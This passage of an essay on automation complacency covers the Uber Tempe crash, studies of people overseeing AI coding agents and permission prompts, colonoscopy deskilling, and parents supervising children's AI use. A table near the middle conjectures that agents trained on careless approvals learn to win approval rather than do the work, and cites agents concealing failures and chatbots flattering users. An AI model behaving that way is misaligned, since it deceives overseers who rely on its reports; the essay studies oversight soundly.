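But she will struggle to find out whether it is. To be 95% sure from her own experience, she would have to check about 10,000 lists in a row without finding a mistake, which would take 27 years at one list a day. She needs records from many other families, or from whoever tested the system. Once she stops checking, she learns almost nothing more about how reliable it is.

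The quality of the check matters as much as the reliability of the system. With one mistake in 1,000 lists, the check is worth less than $3 if she catches fewer than 30% of mistakes. The players in the airport-screening game caught 27% of the rarest items. If she did no better, she would be right to think her checks were a waste of time. But she might be better off improving them than giving them up, for example by reading the list aloud and comparing it with the labels on the boxes.

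#### When one person pays and another is harmed

The daughter makes the $3 worth of effort to check each list, but her father suffers nearly all the harm from a mistake. The rule has so far ignored this by treating them as one person. Suppose she gives his loss only a tenth of its full weight. With one mistake in 1,000 lists, the check then seems to her to be worth 80 cents, so she skips it, even though it would prevent $8 worth of harm on average.

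On these figures, she checks only if at least about one list in 270 contains a mistake. If the true rate is between one in 270 and one in 2,700, she will skip checks that are worth making. To make the right choice at one in 1,000, she has to count at least three-eighths of her father's loss in her decision.

Even if she cares about her father, she can easily give too little weight, when she is tired, to a harm that will probably never happen.

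A nurse with twelve patients can't attend to the others while she checks one. If that raises the cost of a check from $3 to $10, skipping it may be the right decision, even at one mistake in 1,000. The employer who assigned her twelve patients is largely responsible for that cost.

We also can't decide how much checking is enough from the dependant's interests alone. If the checks don't burden him, he benefits from having his daughter do them however reliable the system becomes, so a fair standard has to count her time as well as his safety.

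### Less checking and less harm

When a more reliable system replaces an old one, a carer can check far less and the person she looks after can still be safer. Suppose the old system gets 1% of items wrong, and the carer checks every item and catches 80% of the mistakes, which leaves mistakes in 0.2% of items. The new system gets 0.1% wrong, and she checks only 5% of items. Mistakes now remain in about 0.1% of items, half as many as before.

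| System | Items checked | Mistakes caught, per 100,000 items | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 1% wrong | 100% | 800 of 1,000 | 200 |
| New, 0.1% wrong | 5% | 4 of 100 | 96 |
| New, 0.1% wrong | None | 0 of 100 | 100 |
| New, 0.1% wrong | 100% | 80 of 100 | 20 |

A study that measured only her detection rate would show a drop from 80% to 4%, but the dependant would still be better off, even if she stopped checking altogether. The same caution applies to the cockpit experiment. The two constant groups caught a similar share of failures, so the group with the more reliable system must have missed fewer.

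But the carer could still be complacent, even though her dependant is safer than before. At the costs used for the daughter's list, a check is worth making when one item in 1,000 is wrong. Checking everything again would take 95,000 more checks. These would cost $285,000 and prevent 76 mistakes that would do $760,000 of harm, so she is checking less than she should.

The comparison also assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. If the new system's mistakes are on average a little more than twice as harmful as the old system's, the dependant ends up worse off. This could easily happen if the old system often listed a vitamin twice, while the new one rarely makes mistakes but occasionally leaves out a heart drug.

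When the possible loss is very large, a cheap check may be worth making even on a highly reliable system. If a failure would do $10 million worth of harm, a $3 check that catches 80% of failures is worth making unless failures occur less than about once in 2.7 million uses. No family will use a system often enough to establish that its failure rate is that low.

Failures can also happen at the same time. A faulty software update might disable the bed sensors in every room of a care home on the same night, and staff who could cope with one fall might then face several. The average failure rate over a year wouldn't reflect this risk.

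Occasional checks are quite good at finding a recurring fault. If the carer checks 5% of items and catches 80% of the mistakes in them, she has a 56% chance of finding the fault within 20 faulty items and a 98% chance within 100. But this assumes she can recognise the fault. If the system has misunderstood a prescription in a way that she would too, she could check every item and never find the mistake.

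Finally, a good record applies only to the conditions that produced it. A company may change the model behind a chatbot, or a child may start asking about things that never interested him before. The carer remembers hundreds of good evenings, but few of them are evidence of how the system will handle the new situation.

### The Tempe crash

By March 2018, Uber's automated test cars had driven an 11-mile loop through Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times. Each car drove itself while an operator sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. Just before 10 p.m. on March 18, one of the cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

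The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movements each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

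With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the operator to take over. It did not alert her until that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before impact.

A television show was streaming on the operator's phone throughout the trip. An internal camera recorded her looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, during an earlier lap on the same stretch of road where the crash happened. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it.

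The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It called the Uber operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and found that the company had not adequately recognised this risk or taken effective measures against it.

Moray and Inagaki's objection is weak in this case. The operator would have missed part of a television show by watching the road, but looking away risked killing someone outside the car. No plausible estimate of the failure rate would make it reasonable to look away for 26.5 seconds at a time, especially in a car that Uber was testing because it expected failures.

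It is less clear that reliability made her inattentive. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, so she had plenty of opportunity to get used to it, but we can't tell from one crash whether she would have watched a less reliable car more closely. A vigilance decrement, in which she would have started out watching carefully and then tired, is unlikely because the show was already streaming before the car reached a public road.

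About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. In the emergency, however, Uber's design relied on her to notice the danger unprompted. As in Bainbridge's first premise, the designers left the operator the part of driving that their system couldn't yet do.

Uber had removed other safeguards. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, which Uber disabled while its system was driving because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, and the automatic brakes avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators per car to one, who had to both watch the road and record unusual events. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors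 rarely reviewed the recordings.

The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. The website Visual Expert calls this surprising, because the board also accepted that people are very bad at monitoring automation. The criticism is fair for ordinary lapses, which a company should expect if it relies on unbroken human attention. But the operator chose to stream a show, even though Uber's rules prohibited using a phone. Uber's responsibility for relying on a rule it hardly enforced doesn't excuse her for breaking it.

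When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car again. It also installed a camera system that alerted the driver and reported to a supervisor when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds.

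## How people oversee today's AI assistants and agents

Uber's operator had to watch a road, but a person who oversees an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps on its own) more often has to decide whether to accept finished work. Much of the evidence on how well people do this comes from programming, where researchers can plant a mistake and know for certain whether anyone fixed it.

### Feeling vigilant and being vigilant

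In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) began by asking 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. Some had done so on purpose, because the task was unimportant or they were in a hurry. One had checked a system's work at first, then stopped after deciding it was good enough. Others realised only afterwards what they had done, including one who became careful again when an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. One user said that even a long exchange could be mindless if it consisted of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever hadn't worked.

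The researchers then had 36 people write small Python programs with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code with a visible failure for the third. Participants had to get the code through a set of automatic checks before handing it over. Code with a visible failure did not pass these checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. Code with a silent defect passed, although it broke a less obvious requirement or went wrong in unusual cases. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

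Participants readily recognised the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

People who missed a defect rarely suspected that they had. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they handed over faulty code. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not.

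More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect on how many defects people fixed.

Most participants did check. The study followed each of the 71 cases to see how far the checking got.

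| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the automatic ones | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest loss came early, because many checks were too general to find anything. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A daughter makes a similarly general check when she asks an AI system whether her father's medicine list is correct. Comparing the list with his last hospital letter could reveal a missing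 drug.

Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish how carefully people think they checked, what they visibly did, and whether they dealt with the defect. These often didn't match, but people's impressions of their own care were still somewhat informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. "Did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" may therefore be a more useful question than "Am I sure?" However, participants gave these ratings after each task, so finding a defect may itself have made them feel thorough. They also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes), but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

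Between rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had done. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants' confidence hardly changed and they checked no more often than before, but they chose their checks and understood the results better. Everyone received the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since only six people had the second sequence. The 9% rate is another reason for doubt, because participants caught about 39% of silent defects that came before that round's visible failure. If the failure's effect had simply worn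 off, the rate should have returned to roughly that level.

The experiment also differs from daily life in ways that would have opposite effects on vigilance. The agent's first attempt was faulty in two out of three tasks, which should have made participants suspicious. People have less reason to check a real agent that seldom fails. But nobody would suffer if the experiment's code was wrong, and one participant gave this as a reason for making less effort.

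### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to compare how new and experienced users oversee it. At the time, Claude Code asked permission before each action by default, but users could turn on auto-approval to let it act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

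Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

These figures could describe growing complacency. Most sessions go well, so people stop checking each step, and some of them will stop checking steps that need it. The rise in interruptions doesn't rule this out, because people who approve every action can refuse one and so have little need to interrupt. If users interrupted 1% of turns when they approved actions themselves and 21% when they didn't, an increase in auto-approval from 20% of turns to 40% would raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9% without anyone becoming more watchful. These hypothetical rates are rather extreme, but a smaller gap could still explain part of the rise.

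Anthropic prefers the other reading, that experienced users have learned where to look. These users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting, which the company takes as a sign of active monitoring. Data from its own staff give this reading some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent was getting better, the staff were probably right to step in less.

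But users don't always interrupt because they caught a mistake. They interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that its default settings push beginners towards approving each action. Selection could also affect the results, because people who dislike the agent are unlikely to stay for 750 sessions.

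Both readings may be partly right. A programmer can become better at noticing that an agent has misunderstood the whole task and worse at noticing that it is about to delete the wrong file.

To tell complacency from better-aimed supervision, Anthropic would need to know which actions were mistakes and whether users stopped them in time. It could then follow the same users as they gained experience and compare how they did on tasks of similar difficulty. Users who were growing complacent would stop a smaller share of serious mistakes, while for those who were aiming their supervision better, that share would hold steady or rise even as they let more harmless actions pass. Interruption rates for auto-approved sessions alone would also help, because they would exclude the effect of users switching from one setting to the other. A falling share of mistakes stopped wouldn't prove complacency if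 the missed ones were trivial, since a check has to be worth the effort.

### What people do with permission prompts

Anthropic has since run a test that included a known danger, though it involved permission prompts rather than interruptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published later that year in August, reported 97%. Neither number proves carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they may be saving their attention for decisions where they have something to add.

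A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Signal detection theory gives a rough explanation. If the testers refused harmless prompts about 3% of the time, as often as ordinary users refuse prompts of any kind, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8 and their criterion (c) about 1.5. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have refused about 65% of the dangerous commands, but also about 35% of the harmless ones, which would make the agent almost unusable. Professional testers can surely recognise a clearly dangerous command when they read it, so the low sensitivity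 more likely means that many of them clicked without reading.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had already dealt with 50 prompts may have clicked fastest. Still, a decline of that size within a single session is hard to dismiss, and it resembles the decline in Mackworth's experiments more than the slow growth of trust over months.

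Anthropic published these results to justify a change to Claude Code. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which software reviews the agent's actions and blocks the ones it classes as dangerous. The software blocked 89% of the commands used in the test. The programmer Simon Willison already agrees that constant approval fails, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he asks for more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

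Many users had stopped approving actions one by one before the change. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had ever turned them off or told Claude not to ask again about a type of command. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode than under the old default. The February figures therefore describe an arrangement that many users no longer have. They used to check each step, at least in name, and now mostly wait for the system to interrupt them. They may well be safer, since their own checks caught so little. But if the software misses one dangerous command in nine, as it did in the test, they now have even less reason to be watching when one gets through.

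### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Users recover from fatigue, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI systems erodes the abilities needed to supervise them. They extend Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants to AI agents. Their evidence varies considerably from one step of the argument to the next.

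| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A user has to pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time, and the agent produces more than she can review. | Direct: research on developers who use coding agents |
| She tires of approving things and relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. | Direct: the same research, and developers' own accounts |
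| Because she no longer does the work herself, she loses skill and thinks less critically. | Mostly analogy: older automation, medicine, and people who write or learn with chatbots |
| With less skill and a poorer grasp of what the agent has done, she misses more failures and struggles to take over. | Partly direct: developers report feeling distant from the code. The rest comes from older automation |
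| Developers train agents on her careless approvals, and the agents become better at winning approval than at doing the work. | Conjecture, supported by findings that users prefer chatbots that flatter them and that agents sometimes conceal failures |

The second step has the strongest evidence. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* trusted passing checks in this way, and the testers refused less often as they saw more prompts.

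In the third step, a passing problem becomes a lasting one, but there is little direct evidence that this happens with agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI system. But those people weren't supervising an agent, and a brain measurement during a task doesn't show what someone can do without help a month later. If using agents made people much worse overseers, one might expect heavy users to have done worse in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, yet they did about as well as everyone else. That experiment had 36 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Good programmers may also be the ones who use agents most, which could hide a decline.

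The slogan may also be wrong about which activity causes the decline. Skills fade when people stop doing a task, whether or not they supervise whatever now does it. Careful supervision might preserve some skill, because the supervisor has to keep thinking about how the work should be done. Participants in the coding experiment became better overseers within one session, once they learned what they had missed. "Delegation degrades the overseer" would fit the evidence better, though it is a less surprising claim.

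The last step, about training, would matter most if true, because some people's inattention would then harm everyone who uses the agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as "potential". It requires developers to treat approval as proof of good work, so a developer who also checked the work independently could weaken or break it.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while its plan is still unfolding. They also think that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. These arguments give good reason to expect adaptation to be difficult, but weaker reason to expect vigilance to decline. The users who approve commands with little scrutiny but reject 39% of plans may already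 be adapting.

### Deskilling in colonoscopy

The third step needs evidence that people do worse without AI after they have got used to having it, and medicine provides some. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. From then on, the doctors worked with the software on some days and without it on others.

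The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from about three months before the introduction of AI assistance with unassisted ones from the three months after it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, which both strongly affect how common adenomas are.

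The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. A heavier workload is one possible explanation, since busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study included 795 colonoscopies from before the software was introduced and 1,382 from after, with and without AI, even though it left out the first 100 at each centre. The researchers also didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

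The researchers told The Hospitalist that they were surprised to see a larger drop at centres with higher starting rates. Chance would produce the same pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three, regardless of the software it buys.

It is also unclear how much harm the drop did. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and after (0.062 and 0.063). These adenomas matter most for cancer, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a real difference.

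If routine use of AI weakens doctors' unassisted skills, trials may overestimate its benefit. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days when the software was active. A trial that compared only those days with unassisted days in the same period would show an improvement of 2.9 percentage points, even though detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than before the software was introduced. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, has raised the possibility that earlier trials overestimated the benefit of AI because using it had already weakened the skills of the doctors in the unassisted group.

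#### Rebuttals and later studies

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, object to the word "deskilling". They think the doctors may have reallocated their skill. When software reliably spots growths, a doctor can spend less effort on searching each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what she finds. This becomes dangerous, in their view, only if hospitals don't preserve the abilities that doctors need when the software is missing or wrong.

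The study contains little sign of that division of work, though it would be a sensible one. If doctors had become better at exposing the bowel wall, that should have helped them find more adenomas, but overall they found fewer. The days without software were also exactly when van de Sande and colleagues think the old abilities matter. In a published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

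Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since tested whether the loss lasts. In their prospective study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, they followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

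| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. The inexperienced doctors seem to have found polyps at a higher rate at the end than at the beginning, largely because the three with the lowest starting rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase. This gain almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between doctors. Of the 13 doctors, six found polyps less often at the end than at the beginning, five more often, and two about equally often.

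This is reassuring, but it isn't a straightforward failure to replicate, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and end once the software is gone. An earlier experiment had found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when they have AI help. If the Polish doctors had got used to waiting for the software to mark something, they could have searched less on the days without it, even though they were still able to search. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling. A night nurse whose bed sensors work on only some wards could likewise check less carefully on the others.

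The Norwegian study also used a different measure and different software, and AI made no significant difference to its experienced doctors even while they were using it. Doctors who gain little from a tool may have little reason to depend on it. The results for the experienced group are compatible with a range from a moderate loss to a small gain (an odds ratio between 0.76 and 1.12). They are evidence against a lasting drop as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but a smaller drop remains possible. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced. But doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss.

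Together, the colonoscopy studies make a short-term drop in unassisted performance plausible and a large, lasting loss of skill in experienced doctors less likely. They are weaker evidence about people who never had the skill, because even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. The results could differ for trainees who learn with the software from their first day.

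### Following people for longer

Field studies that measure error detection over weeks or months appear to be scarce. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) searched four databases for research on AI and doctors' diagnoses. Only one study, the Polish one, had direct evidence on unassisted skill after exposure to AI, and Sánchez classed it as a "signal" that needs confirmation. That count leaves out the Norwegian trial, which appeared in June 2026, so it is probably a slight undercount.

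None of the available studies measures how well people catch an AI system's errors over a long period. Dissanayake and colleagues knew exactly which errors people missed, but they observed each person for only one session and call for longer studies. Anthropic can compare beginners with people who have used its agent hundreds of times, but its published usage figures don't show what share of the agent's mistakes either group caught. The colonoscopy studies cover months or years, but they measure how well doctors detected polyps, not how well they caught the AI system's errors. A doctor could remain good at spotting polyps and still become too ready to believe the software when it marks nothing.

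A better study would follow the same users for several months and occasionally plant a harmless error in the AI system's work. The errors would have to be rare, because participants who found one every few days might stay vigilant, and the researchers would then miss the decline they were trying to measure. In the cockpit experiment, people stayed more alert when the reliability of their automation kept changing, and a visible failure may have had a similar effect on the programmers. But at one error a month, each participant would provide only six observations in half a year, so the researchers would need hundreds of participants to detect a moderate decline.

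## Children: chatbots, AI toys and parental supervision

Researchers can't safely plant a dangerous answer in a four-year-old's chat with a toy the way they can plant a mistake in a computer program, so what they know about parents comes mostly from surveys, interviews and comparisons with older kinds of protection, such as swimming lessons. The debate over whether machines would lead parents to neglect their children began well before machines could hold a real conversation with a child.

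### The robot nanny dispute

By 2010, companies in Japan and South Korea were developing robots to mind small children. Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, warned in *The crying shame of robot nannies* that parents might leave their children with these machines for far too long. They reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A robot nanny has to let parents stay away longer than television does, or it won't sell. A child in front of a television gets restless after a while, so the parent has to keep looking in.
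2. Parents will trust a robot only if it keeps the child from physical harm. Some robots already sent pictures to a parent's phone, but a parent who has to keep watching the pictures gains little. Manufacturers will therefore build robots that monitor the child and call the parent only when something unusual happens.
3. Children readily treat robots as friends. Parents may also overestimate a robot and imagine that it can meet a child's emotional needs.
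4. Parents will then leave their children with robots for longer, perhaps for most of the day.
5. A robot may recognise a sad face, but it can't work out whether the child has lost a toy or suffered abuse. Young children who spend most of their time with such a carer could develop attachment disorders.
6. The law will do little to stop this, because neglect becomes harder to prove as robots get better at preventing injury.

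Sharkey and Sharkey cite a British couple who left their 16-month-old alone at home while they went to work, about three times and for up to three hours. A court sentenced both parents to two years in prison, although there was no evidence of physical harm. They would have been very unlikely to be prosecuted if they had stayed in another room with a baby monitor.

The fourth step has the least support. Sharkey and Sharkey concede that a couple of hours a day with a robot is probably no worse than watching television, so they need a reason to expect much longer absences. They quote customer reviews of a Hello Kitty robot, including one by a mother who wrote that it kept her 18-month-old occupied "for hours on end". They couldn't authenticate the reviews, and some read like jokes.

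The computer scientist Joanna Bryson replied in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*. She argued that no company wants to be liable for harming a child, so manufacturers would undersell their robots as toys or monitoring devices and warn that they don't replace an adult. Parents would keep legal responsibility, which she thinks is right. They would discover for themselves that a robot can keep a child busy, and would learn how to use it properly from magazines, chat shows and occasional horror stories in the news. A responsible adult would still have to be near enough to handle emergencies.

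Bryson conceded that the adult might give more attention to other things, or look after more children at once. She didn't find this very alarming, but this change matters most for oversight.

In a rejoinder, *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* (2010), Sharkey and Sharkey accepted that robots were more likely to arrive by stealth than through false advertising. Bryson's warning labels reminded them of a San Francisco shop that sold marijuana pipes under a sign saying they were only for tobacco. They also added a step to their argument, taken from another commentator, Blay Whitby. In this account, parents start with good intentions and may limit the time a child spends alone with the robot, but they relax those limits when they work long hours. They leave a little more of the childcare to the robot with each upgrade and as their trust grows.

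This argument is better than the original because it doesn't depend on companies being dishonest or parents not caring. But it leaves open how far the process will go, and Bryson's horror stories might stop it early. To do that, they would have to outweigh hundreds of uneventful evenings at home. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, people may have stayed careful only briefly after seeing their own agent fail, and a news story about somebody else's child is probably a weaker reminder than that.

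Bryson was largely right about how companies would sell these products. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) lists several talking AI toys now on sale, including Curio's Grem and Gabbo, and their makers sell them as toys rather than nannies. But parents may still use AI to mind their children without any advertisement suggesting it, as the parent on Reddit did by leaving a four-year-old with ChatGPT.

### What parents hand over now

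In April 2026 the Chicago hospital Lurie Children's surveyed 1,004 US parents of children aged 17 or younger for *AI and Parenting*. Thirty-four percent said their children used AI tools, toys or chatbots. The children had started at an average age of ten, and the most common uses were general information, entertainment and homework.

The hospital also reports that 55% of parents said their child used AI unsupervised. Only 34% of parents reported any use, so the 55% must be a share of that group, or about 190 parents. They aren't necessarily careless, since a 16-year-old can look up the causes of the First World War without a parent beside her. The published results don't separate her from a five-year-old using an AI toy.

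Nearly all the parents (96%) thought that parents should set rules or limits on children's use of AI, but 28% had set none. Most of the parents without rules must therefore have thought that parents should set them.

Parents also defer to AI on some decisions. In the same survey, 81% had used AI for help with parenting, most often for health or medical information, and 31% had followed its advice over their instincts. That may have been wise, since a parent's instincts about a fever can be wrong. Half said they always double-checked the advice, but people tend to overestimate how much they check, so the true share is probably lower.

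#### Play

Parents of small children would also like help with play. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten US parents about an imagined chatbot that would join in children's games. Seven thought it could relieve some of their burden, and four pictured it keeping the children busy while they did something else. Three said that playing with small children could be mentally exhausting. But nine of the ten felt they would have to take an active part in making the AI safe.

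These wishes conflict, because a parent who sits beside the child to supervise the chatbot gets little rest. Some of the parents hoped that controls and alerts would reduce how much they had to watch. Nine of the ten had graduate or professional degrees, and all were talking about a product that didn't exist, so after six months of everyday use they might supervise less than they intended.

*Designing Parent-child-robot Interactions to Facilitate In-Home Parental Math Talk with Young Children* (2023) describes a robot meant to get parents talking to their children about maths. Parents said it gave them ideas, but they preferred the robot to play with the child without them.

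There is little research on how children use AI toys. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) describes children playing with Curio's toys. Their conversations with the toys often broke down, but the children stayed interested. They tested and provoked the toys, and their play became increasingly adversarial. A parent who listens carefully to the first session may therefore learn little about later ones, when the child may be insulting the toy to see how it responds.

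#### The "parent double"

In *Parental Acceptance of Children's Storytelling Robots*, Lin, Šabanović and colleagues (2021) had 18 US parents of two- to five-year-olds try two reading robots with their children, for about five minutes each, and then imagine having a storytelling robot for daily use at home. Some parents saw it as a replacement for themselves, which the researchers call a "parent double". These parents thought of screens as a way to keep a child occupied, but wanted the robot to take over part of their job.

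One mother wanted ten minutes to pack lunches while the robot told the story. Another wanted it to reread the same book as often as her daughter asked, and a third hated reading chapter books aloud. Some hoped the robot would raise difficult subjects such as sex and death.

Parents also expected the robot to need less supervision than the internet. One mother said she would trust "a pre-programmed thing made for kids" more than YouTube, where a child might wander into something unsuitable. But parents wanted the robot to answer whatever questions the child asked during the story. To do that, a robot has to generate its own answers, which means it can say things its makers never approved. A parent who trusts a generative AI toy like a talking book is therefore relying on a safeguard, fixed content, that the toy doesn't have.

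Some parents refused to give up any story time. One exhausted mother already left some stories to television, but even she worried that she wouldn't know what her child imagined if a robot told the story instead of her. Similarly, a nurse who no longer lifts a patient loses a chance to hear about his symptoms.

### What parents know about teenagers' use

Parents often don't know whether their teenagers use chatbots, and so whether there is anything to supervise. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents, conducted in autumn 2025. In the survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did. 18% of parents said theirs didn't, and about three in ten weren't sure. Roughly four in ten parents had never talked to their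 teenager about chatbots.

At least a fifth of the teenagers who use chatbots (13 out of 64) have a parent who doesn't know they do or won't say so. The share is higher if some of the parents who said their teenager uses chatbots were wrong.

This shows that many parents have limited knowledge, but not that they have become less vigilant. McClain and colleagues surveyed these families only once, and detecting a decline takes at least two measurements. Many of the parents may never have watched closely, perhaps because they considered a teenager's phone private. Teenagers may also have taken up chatbots faster than their parents learned about them. And knowing about chatbot use isn't the same as supervising it. A parent may know that a child uses a chatbot and never ask about it, or know nothing about chatbots and still notice that something is wrong.

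To find a decline in parental vigilance, researchers would have to follow the same families from the first weeks of use and compare what parents believed with what their children were doing. They would also have to account for age, since parents can reasonably watch a 17-year-old less closely than a 13-year-old.

Parents' lack of knowledge still matters, because many object to some of the things their teenagers might be doing with chatbots, and they can't act on those objections if they don't know about the chatbot. Only 18% were comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and fewer than a third were comfortable with casual conversation.

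### Does protection make parents watch less?

Swimming lessons are meant to make children safer, but they may also make parents less vigilant. *Using ERIC to Assess Implementation Science in Drowning Prevention Interventions* describes a 2014 study in which Morrongiello and colleagues surveyed 387 Canadian parents four times over eight months. Their children, aged two to five, were taking swimming lessons. As the lessons went on, parents rated their children as better swimmers and better able to keep themselves safe. Parents who thought their child could avoid drowning came to believe the child needed less supervision.

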